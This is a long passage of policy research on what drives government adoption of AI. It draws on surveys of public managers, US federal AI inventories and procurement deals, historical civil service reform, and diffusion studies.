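Passing a law requires much less capacity than running a system. A legislature needs a majority and a text, which it can copy, as seventeen states did with the Arkansas price-control statute. Running a system takes equipment, specialists, cooperation between departments and maintenance every year. Tolbert and colleagues cite earlier work by Jill Clark, who concluded that resources matter most for complex policies that require new administrative machinery. They also point out that some adoptions are merely symbolic.

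Research on e-government shows how much the choice of measure matters. By 2000 all fifty states had a website, so a researcher who recorded only whether each state had adopted e-government would have found no differences to explain. The states differed in what their websites could do, and those differences were related to IT arrangements and education. Wealth, too, began to matter only once states had to keep improving their websites.

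West's team scored what a visitor to a website could see, so even these scores leave out most of the work behind the site. Population and income are also poor measures of capacity, and state revenue per person, the measure closest to spare money, did not predict e-government either. The evidence supports the claim that specialized organization helps a government run complex technology, but not the broader claim that rich governments are ahead in everything.

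AI products also differ in what a buyer needs to use them. A town needs little more than permission to open a chatbot account, but to use software that ranks benefit claims by risk, it needs years of reliable case records and someone who can tell when the ranking is wrong.

### What predicts AI use in public offices

For *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?* (2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi surveyed 576 public managers in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden. They recruited the managers through a commercial survey panel in March 2024. Managers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that their organization had extensively adopted AI in public services, internal operations and policy decisions. Of the managers, 52% said at least one AI project was fully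 in use, and 63% said at least one was planned. Only 21% reported no planned projects, which supports the premise that most governments have some motive to adopt AI.

Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi compared 14 possible causes using standardized coefficients, which show how many standard deviations reported adoption rises when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The benefits managers expected from AI had the largest coefficient (0.22), followed by a clear AI strategy (0.18), a belief that citizens want AI services (0.13), in-house expertise (0.13), support from leaders (0.12) and a culture open to innovation (0.10). The AI budget had no significant effect, although the questions on leaders' support also asked whether leaders provided money.

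Four of these six factors are forms of capacity, broadly defined, but the strongest is a motive. The questions on benefits covered both a lighter workload and a better image, so they combine need with the wish to look modern. The survey therefore supports the view that capacity matters, but not that motives make no difference.

National government support seems to have had almost no effect, with a coefficient of 0.04. This is weak evidence against mandates because the survey asked whether national policies on ethics and data protection were clear, not whether anyone had ordered the organization to use AI. National support also had a coefficient of 0.25 in a model with only outside influences, which fell to almost nothing when Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi added internal factors such as strategy. If a ministry's policy leads agencies to write a strategy, and the strategy leads to adoption, a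 model that holds strategy constant will hide the ministry's influence.

A bigger problem is that the same manager rated both the causes and the result. A manager who has seen an AI tool work will report adoption and expect benefits, so adoption may have raised expectations rather than the reverse. An optimistic manager may also rate everything highly. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi do not claim that the sample is representative, and about 15% of managers did not know how many projects their organization had in use.

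Self-reporting also affected the results on size. About 60% of European managers reported at least one working project, whether their organization had 50 employees or 5,000, but Japan's full count of local governments found that small towns lagged far behind. The Japanese count recorded office-wide policy, while the European managers could answer for their own team, so one enthusiastic department would be enough for them to report a project.

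Interviews can better show when each kind of capacity matters. In *Exploring artificial intelligence adoption in public organizations*, Neumann, Guirguis and Steiner (2022) compared two state-owned companies, two national ministries, two regional agencies and two municipalities in Switzerland. They interviewed 17 people between August 2020 and July 2021 and grouped the organizations by their experience with AI.

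The four least experienced organizations, three of which were introducing chatbots, relied on a few motivated employees and on outside partners. Budgets and staffing mattered little at this stage. In the two organizations with moderate experience, AI had begun to affect core work. Budgets, skilled staff, strategy and support from senior managers became very important there. The two state-owned companies, one with about 50 AI projects and the other with about 100, could develop complex systems themselves. They still needed support from senior managers, and friction between the units that built the tools and those that had to use them became a larger problem. Outside pressures such as competition and regulation were mostly unimportant at every stage.

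Lack of capacity therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to expanding AI than to trying it. Two of the organizations also had working chatbots that had not met their goals. But only two organizations were at each of the higher stages, and the interviewees were assessing their own projects. All eight organizations had at least one AI project, so the comparison cannot explain why others have none.

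In other research on local government, orders from above matter more. Neumann and colleagues describe work by Patrick Mikalef and others on German, Norwegian and Finnish municipalities. Pressure and incentives from government were among the strongest influences on those municipalities' ability to use AI, and pressure from the public mattered less. This is nearly the opposite of what Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi found, but the questions differ, since government pressure and incentives are closer to an order than a clear ethics policy is.

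### Jobs and incentives in US federal agencies

*AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) examines employment in US federal agencies from 2019 to 2024. Pieroni and Rossello Roig gave each occupation a fixed score for how well AI can do its tasks, and calculated each agency's exposure as the average score of its employees. An agency's exposure can therefore rise only if its mix of jobs changes, and this could happen without the agency using any AI. The paper's title is misleading because the study does not measure AI use, as Pieroni and Rossello Roig acknowledge.

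One study found that as agencies moved toward occupations more exposed to AI, their share of routine jobs fell and their share of professional and technical jobs rose. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the routine share and a rise of 1.5 points in the professional and technical share. The method itself may produce part of this pattern, because hiring analysts in place of clerks changes both the exposure score and the professional and technical share. The result is still useful for the argument about capacity, since it suggests that agencies have been gaining the kind of staff who could evaluate AI, whether or not they have bought any.

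Their theoretical model is more informative about adoption. An agency director chooses how much AI to use, and elected politicians weigh better services against cost, opposition and job losses. The director's best choice satisfies

θB′ + αQ′ = C′ + P′

where each term is the effect of adding a little more AI. On the left are the director's gains: a stronger case for a large budget (θB′) and better performance (αQ′). On the right are the extra financial cost (C′) and the extra political trouble (P′), such as hostile hearings or press coverage. If the left side is larger, the director adds more AI until the two sides are equal.

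The equation shows why motive and capacity are hard to separate. Two directors who care equally about performance (the same α) will still choose different amounts of AI if only one's agency has good records and trained staff, because the same software improves that agency's performance more. Modernization signaling enters through θ, which is above zero if visible investment in technology helps justify a budget. An order from the president may work mainly through P′, since a director who follows an order faces less blame than one who acted alone. The model is theoretical, and Pieroni and Rossello Roig did not estimate these terms from data on AI use.

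### What Washington ordered

An order can require an agency to use a particular tool, or only to report its tools and organize itself to use them. American presidents have mostly issued the second kind. In the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), Donald Trump asserted that agencies had already recognized the power of AI to improve their work, so he took their motive for granted. The order required agencies to list their uses of AI. The lists cover current and planned uses but leave out classified and sensitive ones, according to GovCDOIQ's *Federal AI Use Case Repository*.

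President Biden's October 2023 order called for further responsible use of AI in government, according to AGORA's summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The budget office's March 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, turned this into requirements for governance and for safeguards on rights and safety. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, treats this memorandum and its 2025 successor as "intermediate instruments", which translate general principles into structures and procedures that agencies can put into practice.

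The Trump administration's April 2025 memorandum closely followed the Biden guidance, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. It gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer if they had none, 180 days to publish a strategy and 270 days to write internal policies, including one on generative AI, according to the National Law Review. Agencies also had to set up AI governance boards and draw up compliance plans, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. They had 365 days to document safeguards for high-impact uses. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes how this single category replaced Biden's separate ones for rights and safety.

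| | What agencies had to do | What they could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 order | List current and planned uses of AI and share the lists as far as practicable | Whether to use AI, for what, and how much of the list was practicable to share |
| 2023 order and 2024 memorandum | Set up oversight of AI and apply minimum safeguards to uses affecting rights or safety | Which tools to buy and which tasks to give them |
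| 2025 memorandum | Appoint officers, write strategies and policies, remove barriers to adoption, and safeguard high-impact uses | How much AI to use, and in practice which uses counted as high-impact |

None of these documents set a quota for AI use, so an agency could meet every deadline and still use very little AI. If orders from above drive adoption, what Washington required should appear in nearly every agency close to the deadline, whatever its size or skills. If capacity matters more, agencies should still differ in everything the orders left open.

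In 2025 the administration focused on obstacles to adopting AI rather than motives for it. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the gap in adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates." In Pieroni and Rossello Roig's model, this amounts to trying to lower the cost and political risk of AI for directors who already saw reasons to use it.

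Safeguards can encourage or discourage adoption. They add work to high-impact uses, which could make an agency prefer tools that only summarize documents. They also give a director a procedure to point to if something goes wrong, which could make a consequential use easier to defend. The Office of Management and Budget presents the safeguards as a way to speed up innovation without losing the public's trust, but whether they do so is an empirical question.

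Orders may also work by building capacity. Chief AI officers, boards and strategies resemble the technology boards and chief information officers that were associated with better state websites after 2000. But the states had mostly set these up for their own purposes, and having a separate IT department made no difference to the websites. In the European survey, adoption was associated with strategies that managers found clear and helpful, but the average manager did not rate their own organization's strategy that highly. A deadline can get a strategy written in 180 days, but it can't ensure that the staff who have to use it will find it helpful.

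## Do the causes change as a technology spreads?

Governments that adopt AI early may have different reasons from those that adopt it late. If so, need, ideology, the wish to look modern, capacity and mandates could each be the main cause in a different period. An agency with a bad backlog might buy software early to clear it, and an agency without one might follow ten years later because an office without AI has come to look backward. A researcher who pooled the two would find that need and appearances each had a moderate effect, even though each agency had only one of these motives.

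The sociologist Everett Rogers sorted adopters by when they adopt: innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Mallinson and Jansa describe how this applies to the American states. Innovators have spare resources and wide contacts. The next states follow influential neighbors or states with similar politics. Public opinion then speeds up adoption among the majority, though the more skeptical late majority waits until the policy has become the norm. Laggards may not adopt until their politics change. Later adopters also tend to have less money, which is one reason they wait.

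### Civil service reform in American cities

The best-known evidence for this idea comes from *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker. They studied civil service reform, under which cities hire staff by examination and cannot dismiss them for political reasons. Before the reform, the winning party usually gave city jobs to its supporters and expected them to help it win the next election.

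Tolbert and Zucker traced when 167 cities adopted civil service procedures between 1880 and 1935, and separated cities whose state required them from cities that could choose. New York, Massachusetts and Ohio required the procedures, and cities there adopted them quickly, while they spread slowly elsewhere. Municipal yearbooks show that by 1940 only about 38% of the American cities on record had civil service, 57 years after Congress introduced it for part of the federal workforce.

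Among cities that could choose whether to adopt civil service reform, those that adopted it before about 1915 were more likely to be large and to have a large middle class, which Tolbert and Zucker measured by low shares of manufacturing workers and of people who could not read. Later, these characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early adopters were trying to solve problems in running their cities, while later ones adopted civil service because people had come to expect it of a proper city government. This is Meyer and Rowan's theory of legitimacy, with the addition that legitimacy replaces need as the reason for adoption at some point.

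The finding about mandates is the stronger of the two. It rests on only three states, and a state that orders reform may have cities that already favor it, but the difference in speed was large. However, a mandate can determine when a government adopts a reform without determining how much changes. Congress made merit hiring a condition of federal grants for state welfare, health and unemployment agencies, with a deadline of January 1, 1940. *Elections and Reform* (Ting, Snyder and colleagues, 2011) reports that most states responded with a partial reform, and only six passed a general civil service law between 1938 and 1941. States that passed a general law after 1960 had already done what Washington required, but on average fewer than 20% of their employees had civil service protection before that law, compared with more than 60% afterwards.

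### Why a fading predictor proves little

When city characteristics stopped predicting adoption, Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities were adopting for legitimacy rather than need. But a cause can appear to weaken even when its effect on each city stays the same.

In a hypothetical group of 200 cities, half have a pressing need for reform. In each half, 50 cities have a party boss who opposes reform, and the researcher does not know which ones. A city's chance of adopting reform in a given year is as follows.

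| | Pressing need | No pressing need |
|---|---|---|
| No boss | 30% | 10% |
| Boss | 3% | 1% |

Need triples a city's chance of adoption, and this effect is the same in every city and every year. In the first year, the average chance is 16.5% among the needy cities and 5.5% among the others, so the researcher correctly concludes that need matters a great deal. After ten years, about 38 needy cities have still not adopted, and all but one or two of them have a boss. About 63 of the other cities have not adopted, and 17 of these have no boss. The average chance among the remaining cities is now 4.0% for the needy ones and 3.5% for the others. Need now seems to matter very little, because nearly all the needy cities without a boss have already adopted and dropped out of the comparison.

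The same thing will happen to any cause of early adoption unless the researcher has measured all the important obstacles. Size and class might also have stopped predicting reform for simpler reasons. Cities grew quickly in these decades, so by the 1920s many more of them may have had the problems that only the largest had in 1890. Late adopters also needed fewer experts because they could copy rules that other cities had already tried, which is a form of learning rather than an attempt to look modern.

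New causes may also have arisen. Firefighters, whose jobs often depended on the party in power, formed a national union in 1918 and campaigned for civil service laws. In 1932, they dropped leaflets across Salem, Oregon. Cities where firefighters had organized were more likely to adopt civil service. If a city adopted it in 1930 under pressure from its firefighters, its size and class would not explain the decision in Tolbert and Zucker's data, but legitimacy need not have played any part.

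Adoption dates alone cannot show whether late adopters of civil service rules mainly wanted to look legitimate. If they did, they should have been more likely than early adopters to pass the rules but keep hiring by favor, and their decisions should have followed endorsements from bodies such as the National Municipal League, which promoted civil service.

Ruhil (2003), in *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, analyzed 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that when and where reform happened depended largely on city characteristics, including size, the foreign-born share of residents, region, the length of politicians' terms and whether voters elected the council citywide. State rules mattered too. This is in tension with the claim that city characteristics lost their influence, but does not refute it, because an average over forty years can be strong even if most of the effect came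 in the first fifteen. Kennedy and Fiss found mixed motives among both early and late adopters in their study of hospitals, which is also evidence against a clean shift from need to legitimacy.

### Giving up patronage to keep it from a rival

Ting and colleagues' explanation of state civil service laws relies on neither need nor legitimacy. In their model, voters do not care about good administration. A party that controls government jobs can use them to win votes, and it gets better at this the longer it stays in office. But if it loses, its rival gains control of the jobs. A party that expects to lose therefore has a reason to pass a law that stops any party from controlling them.

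Suppose a party in office can keep patronage or introduce a civil service, and cares only about winning the next two elections. In an otherwise even election, patronage gives the party that controls it a 60% chance of winning, while a civil service makes it 50%. If both elections are otherwise even, a party that keeps patronage can expect 0.6 wins in the first and 0.52 in the second (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), a total of 1.12, compared with 1.0 under a civil service. If the party is certain to lose the first election, it does better by giving up patronage. A civil service would give it a 50% chance in the second election, compared with 40% under patronage, because its rival would control the jobs by then.

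To test the model, Ting and colleagues looked at states where one party had controlled the legislature for at least 60% of the election periods in the twenty years before a general civil service law. The party's average vote in presidential and Senate elections fell from 61% to 56% over those twenty years and was roughly flat afterwards. Its vote also fell in states where it held the governorship and legislature when the law passed, so the reform was not simply the work of an opposition that had just won power. Among 122 cities that one party had dominated, that party's support dropped sharply in the six years before reform.

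The city evidence is less persuasive than it looks. Republicans dominated 83 of the 122 cities, their vote collapsed across the country in the early 1930s, and many cities adopted civil service between 1935 and 1940. A falling Republican vote would therefore precede reform in many cities even if the two were unrelated. The paper does not check for this by comparing cities that reformed with cities that did not reform in the same years. Ting and colleagues also left later research to test whether electoral competition predicts reform better than rising incomes or the growth of government.

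The first version of the model also predicted that parties would often bring patronage back once their prospects improved, but they rarely did. In the revised *Elections and Reform* (2012), Ting and colleagues assumed that a state could not return to patronage, on the grounds that voters like civil service and protected employees lobby to keep it.

Michigan shows how hard it is to separate this motive from need. Republicans had controlled both chambers of its legislature for four decades when they lost to the Democrats in 1932. The share of state employees who left their jobs rose from 11.3% in the year before that election to 22.9% in the first year of Democratic control. A newspaper that supported reform in 1937 complained about the waste of changing minor staff with every administration, and called Michigan a state no longer safe for either party. Close elections gave both parties a reason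 to want protection from each other, and also created a real administrative problem by driving out trained staff.

A party's fear of losing office can arise at any time, which matters for the argument about stages. If that fear drove civil service reform, late adoption would look random to anyone who had data only on population and class. The same motive may apply to AI, since an administration that expects to lose office could use automated rules to limit its successors' discretion. But a new government can replace software much more easily than it can dismiss protected employees.

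### Eighty-three policies, estimated again and again

If causes change as a policy spreads, researchers should get different results depending on when they study it. Mallinson and Jansa tested this on the 83 widely adopted laws in their study. For each law, they ran an event history model on the first few years of adoptions, then reran it each time they added the next year in which a state adopted the law, until they reached the end of the record. For lotteries, the first model covered 1964 to 1973, when only five states had a lottery, and the last ran to 2013.

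The estimated effect of neighbors' adoptions changed substantially until a model included about 20 adopting states, then leveled off for most laws. With only a handful of adopters, some estimates were implausible. Five were around −100 on the log-odds scale, which would mean that neighbors' adoptions made a state's own adoption practically impossible. Estimates seldom changed sign, though, and those for ideological similarity were steadier.

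Mallinson and Jansa expected statistical significance to stabilize too, since more adoptions should make estimates more precise, but it remained erratic. Even among the 22 laws that ever showed a significant neighbor effect, the significance could appear and disappear. For tougher shoplifting penalties, the effect was significant in the second model, then faded until it was indistinguishable from chance. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes in court, it was not significant with 30 adopting states, then became significant, lost significance at around 40 and regained it at 48. Ideological similarity mattered for anti-hazing laws only while the model contained 16 to 19 adopters, so a researcher who studied them then would have reported an ideological effect that researchers studying them earlier or later would not have found.

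Lee Hannah and Mallinson found in 2018 that medical marijuana laws spread among ideologically similar states rather than among neighbors. When they updated the analysis for a 2024 book, with more adoptions, the ideological effect had disappeared. Mallinson and Jansa think the first study probably captured what mattered to early adopters and the second captured the average over the longer history.

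The causes may change as a technology spreads, but the instability of the estimates is better evidence that early findings are unreliable. An estimate close to the cutoff for statistical significance can cross it back and forth when a few states are added, even if the reasons states adopt stay the same. If neighbors had no influence on any law, about four of the 83 laws would still pass the 5% test by chance in any single window, and more would pass in at least one of many windows. Mallinson and Jansa also used the same general-purpose variables for every law and warn against treating the estimates as findings about a particular one.

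Their method would also miss some real changes. Each model includes all the earlier years, so it estimates an average effect since the beginning. If neighbors doubled the odds of adoption among the first 25 states and made no difference to the rest, the final model would show a moderate effect without revealing that the influence had ended. Analyzing early and late adopters separately, as Tolbert and Zucker did, can reveal such a change, but only if there are enough adoptions in each period. It does not remove the selection problem in the example of the 200 cities.

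Studying only laws that nearly every state adopted creates another bias, because a policy that stalls may have had different causes from the start. Event history models normally assume that every government will eventually adopt. "Cure models", named after medical research on patients who never relapse, also estimate the chance that a government never will. Mallinson and Jansa recommend them once adoption has leveled off, but caution that a government classed as a permanent holdout may still adopt if its politics change.

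### Stages inside one agency

Causes can also change within a single government as it moves from choosing a tool to running it. Chen, Gascó-Hernandez and Esteve (2023), in *The Adoption and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Public Organizations*, examined 22 American state agencies that used chatbots. Agencies adopted them mainly because chatbots seemed easy to use and better than the existing service, and because of supportive leaders, an innovative culture, the past experience of individual staff and an outside shock. Whether a chatbot worked depended more on creating and maintaining its store of answers, on technical skills, staff and money, and on cooperation between agencies.

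The outside shock is a form of need, while much of what mattered afterwards is capacity. Neumann and colleagues found a similar order in Switzerland, where money and staff mattered more at later stages. The chatbot study and the Swiss one included only adopters, but they suggest that "need first, appearances later" describes only one kind of change, and that a government that joins late still has to go through the internal stages from the beginning. A small town that opens its first chatbot account in 2027 and later wants AI to draft benefit decisions will need the same preparation that a large city needed in 2024, even if many other towns already use the chatbot.

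### Early findings about AI

Most research on government AI describes early adopters. Parinandi and colleagues studied 27 state AI laws, and Mallinson and Jansa cite their study as an example of research on a policy that is still spreading. If some states passed more than one of those laws, the number of adopting states could be below 20, and estimates for other laws were still changing in that range. Twenty is a rough guide based on laws that spread among fifty states, and Mallinson and Jansa say their results do not yield a universal rule.

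The evidence from Beraja and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. They counted every facial-recognition contract a Chinese prefecture signed, so prefectures with more unrest stayed in the data after their first purchase instead of dropping out and leaving those with less. But their finding that unrest leads to purchases comes from 2013 to 2019, when police were building up these systems. It may not hold once every department has one and buys mainly to replace old equipment.

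The order that Tolbert and Zucker described may also be reversed for AI. If many governments want the kind of attention that Albania got for its AI minister, the wish to look modern could matter most at first, and need could matter more once the tools are cheap and dependable and buying them no longer makes the news. E-government is another reason not to assume a fixed order, because wealth began to predict the quality of American states' websites only after every state had one.

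AI also spreads much faster than civil service reform did. About half of Japan's prefectures used generative AI in December 2023, and all of them did by October 2025, so whatever distinguished the early adopters predicted a difference of less than two years. In a reform that took half a century to spread, the same kind of predictor would separate governments by decades. There is much more variation to explain among Japan's ordinary municipalities, more than half of which had still not adopted generative AI.

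The technology is also changing as it spreads. A civil service examination did much the same job in 1930 as in 1890, but an agent that processes a change of address is a different product from a chatbot that drafts a speech. A government that was among the last to adopt chatbots can still be among the first to adopt agents. Findings about early adopters could therefore become relevant again with each new kind of AI, if it appeals to governments for the same reasons. Researchers could test this with Japan's yearly survey by estimating what predicted first adoption of generative AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 separately, then doing the same for agents.

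## What AI inventories and purchases show about actual use

Most of the evidence on why governments adopt AI comes from laws, contracts and managers' answers to surveys. Several governments now also publish lists of the AI they use, and researchers can compare these lists with what each explanation predicts. The comparison will mislead them if the lists include tools that hardly anyone uses or omit tools that many people use.

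### What US agencies report

The US federal use case inventories are much larger than the other lists. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, counts 710 uses in 2023, about 2,130 in 2024 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The number of agencies reporting rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025.

| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses per agency, 2024 | Average uses per agency, 2025 |
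|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 15,000 employees) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Large agencies increased their uses by about 85% between 2024 and 2025, and all the others together by about 30%. Large agencies also average more uses, partly because they have more offices that might use AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported about 370 uses and has over 400,000 employees, which is less than one use per 1,000 employees. A small agency with 500 employees and five uses would have 10 per 1,000.

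Five agencies accounted for more than half of all uses in each of the three years, but only the Department of Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs were among the five every year. NASA joined the group in 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security dropped out.

Agencies write their own entries, and some offices are unsure what to include. Some listed statistical programming languages such as R as uses of AI, occasionally more than once, and others did not. The budget office clarified its instructions in 2024 and again in 2025, so part of the growth comes from fuller reporting. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies do not have to report. The inventories also leave out the AI that DOGE deployed, such as its tool for finding "munchable" contracts.

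Many entries also lack a permanent identifier. Brookings matched entries by agency and name, and could link only a little over 1,000 of the 2025 uses to 2024 entries. About half of the 2024 entries had therefore disappeared or changed names, and the data doesn't distinguish abandoned pilots from renamed tools.

### Pilots, contractors and specialists

Of the AI uses for which agencies reported a stage in 2025, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. If the uses with no reported stage are similar, roughly 1,450 of the 3,600 entries are working systems.

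This could mean that agencies start projects for show and lose interest, but growth alone could produce the same figure. If every project succeeded and took a year to go from first listing to full service, the roughly 1,500 uses added since 2024 would still be unfinished, or 41% of the total. If every project succeeded but took two years, the 2,900 added since 2023 would also be unfinished, or 80%. The reported share lies between the two. The inventories don't record what happened to each pilot, so they can't show how many pilots agencies abandoned.

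Fewer than half of the entries, about 1,600, identify who builds the tool. Contractors built about 63% of these tools, alone or with agency staff. Contracting and in-house development are about equally common among projects not yet in service, but contractors had a part in 72% of those in full service, whatever the size of the agency.

Brookings offers two explanations. Agencies may be able to build a prototype but need a vendor to put it into service, or they may rely more on in-house staff for newer projects because those staff have become more capable. A third possibility is that a vendor can sell a finished product that goes into service within weeks, while a tool an agency builds itself may spend a year in testing. Contractors would then have a larger share of working systems even if every in-house project eventually succeeded.

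Federal agencies advertised fewer AI jobs after 2024, even as they reported more uses of AI. Brookings found that federal job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, during a hiring drive ordered by President Biden. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, there were only 160 such advertisements for full-time jobs. Some recently hired specialists probably left too, since the administration was cutting staff and recent hires are easier to dismiss. Agencies still reported 69% more uses in 2025, so they did not need a growing supply of specialists to start projects, though they may need one to finish them or to check what contractors deliver.

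### Chatbots for a dollar

A federal agency usually buys commercial software through a reseller and negotiates its own terms. Cloud software needs both a government-wide security approval called FedRAMP and authorization from the agency's own security staff. Federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, and an AI product can change greatly in that time.

The General Services Administration (GSA) shortened this process with OneGov, a program in which it negotiates directly with software makers for the whole government. GSA (2025) announced in August that any agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. Google and Anthropic also offered their models for a nominal price.

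At a hypothetical ordinary price of $20 per user per month, a chatbot would cost $120,000 a year for an agency with 500 employees and $12 million for one with 50,000. Under the offers, each agency paid $1 and could skip the budget cycle. This removed most of the advantage of better-funded agencies, but it did not address poor records, cautious managers or untrained staff.

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA (2026) raised the figure to about 3.5 million in September. That is well above the number of civilian federal employees, so it must include the armed forces, and a few large orders could cover most of the people with access. GSA also credits the AI deals with savings of about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each person with access. An agency saves money only on something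 it would otherwise have bought, and many of these agencies would probably not have bought a chatbot for every employee at full price.

Having access to AI also does not mean using it, as GSA found when it analyzed the logs of the chatbot it had built for its own staff. During the first five weeks, in March and April 2025, about 35% of employees tried it. Half of those who did sent no more than about six prompts, and only 2% of all employees used it every day. A count based on purchase records would have treated the whole workforce as having adopted AI. In a survey afterwards, the most common complaint was that the chatbot was not part of the software people worked in. These are early figures for a tool much weaker than those on sale now.

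The dollar offers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were due to end on September 30, 2026. OpenAI now charges by usage, at half its normal rate until December 2028, with no minimum order. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on November 25, shows Anthropic's models at 40% off until January 2029. Google still charges 47 cents per agency until February 2027, while xAI charges 42 cents and Perplexity 25 cents until March. The new prices have applied for about two months, so it is too early to tell whether agencies will use these tools less when they have to pay for each task.

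Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, expects most agencies to stay with the products they have. She argues that agencies lose bargaining power once staff have built their work around a product, because switching is a nuisance even when nothing technical prevents it. If she is right, an agency that ordered a chatbot only because it cost a dollar may still be using it in 2029 for reasons other than need or ideology.

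Federal AI spending from August 2025 to September 2026 understates how many people had the tools, because a contract for a dollar can cover a million users. Spending should then jump in October 2026, when OpenAI began charging by usage, even if nobody used the tools more. From then on, spending will track use much more closely, and researchers could compare agencies by how much work they give the models.

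### Britain and New Zealand

Britain has no equivalent of the American total. In a written answer in February 2026, the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in operation (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). The National Audit Office, which audits central government, surveyed public bodies and reported in March 2024 that 37% had deployed AI, with 74 uses among them (*Use of artificial intelligence in government*, 2024). It also found that 70% were piloting or planning to use AI (National Audit Office, *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*).

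The closest substitute is a public register of algorithmic tools, which departments must fill in. It had just over 36 records in late November 2025, according to another of Murray's answers in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), and has since reached 125, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. But the government had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every tool within the register's scope that departments had identified by that March, so most of the new records probably describe tools that departments already had. A researcher who treated the date of each record as the date of adoption would conclude that the deadline had caused use to more than triple in a few months.

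The register should follow purchases more closely, because a team that asks for money for such a tool must now commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This requirement will not cover AI that arrives without a new budget request. Gallagher (2026), in *AI only works well if the foundations are strong*, notes that government now gets AI through everyday software such as Microsoft's Copilot as well as through custom-built systems.

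*Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) reports that in 2026 all 30 British departments in a survey said they used AI, up from 81% a year earlier. Only 30% had generally instructed their staff to use it. The article quotes a public relations firm and gives few details of the method, so the numbers need some caution. If they are right, knowing that a British department uses AI is now as uninformative as knowing that an American state had a website in 2000.

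In New Zealand, 59 organizations reported 545 AI uses in 2026, up from 272 at 70 organizations the year before, according to the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*. Unlike in the United States, the growth cannot come from more organizations taking part. The average per organization rose from about four to about nine, though some of that rise may be because organizations with little to report stopped answering. About 167 uses, or 31%, were in operation, around three times as many as a year earlier. Staff skills, cost and security remained the most common obstacles, but for the first time organizations reported them significantly less often.

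### Who signs up for training

Surveys of employees avoid some of the problems with official lists, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. InnovateUS is a nonprofit that has trained more than 250,000 American public employees. Blake reports in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (2026) that 51% of those who answered its survey before their first course had never used generative AI, and another 14% had used it only in private. The 106,300 responses date from June 2024 to May 2026. Of those who did not use it, 28% said it did not apply to their role, 23% did not know how, and 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to.

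This does not mean that half of American public employees have never used generative AI, because people chose to take the course, and beginners may have been more or less likely than others to enroll. Half of the trainees would be beginners if 40% of the workforce had never used the technology and these people were one and a half times as likely as the others to sign up. Half would also be beginners if 60% had never used it and those who had were one and a half times as likely to sign up.

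The result also varies by group. In a New York State pilot that used the same training, 41% had never used generative AI, according to Government Technology. The national figure is probably also out of date, because it covers two years of rapid change.

GSA's study of its own chatbot shows how much surveys can overstate use. According to the chatbot's logs, 65% of employees had not used it, but only 26% of survey respondents said they had not. About one in six daily users answered the survey, compared with about one in a hundred employees who had never opened the chatbot. Surveys about AI tend to attract people who like it, while beginners' courses attract people who have not tried it, so studies of course participants may understate use.

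Broader surveys disagree too, partly because their questions differ. In late 2025 Gallup found that 43% of US public employees used AI at least a few times a year, up from 17% in 2023, and that 21% used it several times a week or daily (Smart Cities Dive (2026)). The Hoover Institution found that a quarter used generative AI for work tasks. A Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including Britain, France and Germany, found that more than 70% used AI, but only 18% said that governments used it effectively (ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026)).

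Few of these sources measure what the tools do for the public. InnovateUS's trainees reported more confidence after the training, but Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, written by two of the researchers behind the InnovateUS report, leaves open whether training changes everyday work or improves services. It cites 175 Pennsylvania state employees who reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used ChatGPT. That average excludes days when they did not use it.

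### How well each explanation fits

If need drives adoption, the agencies under most strain should list the most uses. But the Social Security Administration, which handles benefit claims from millions of people, reported only 33 in 2025, compared with an average of 211 for large agencies. NASA, which has no queue of claimants, was among the top five. This counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, since one system that reads disability claims could matter more than fifty small tools at NASA. The uses that agencies list do match their work, but this would be true whatever the motive. At Veterans Affairs, 45% of listed uses support health care, and at the Department of Justice, 54% support law enforcement.

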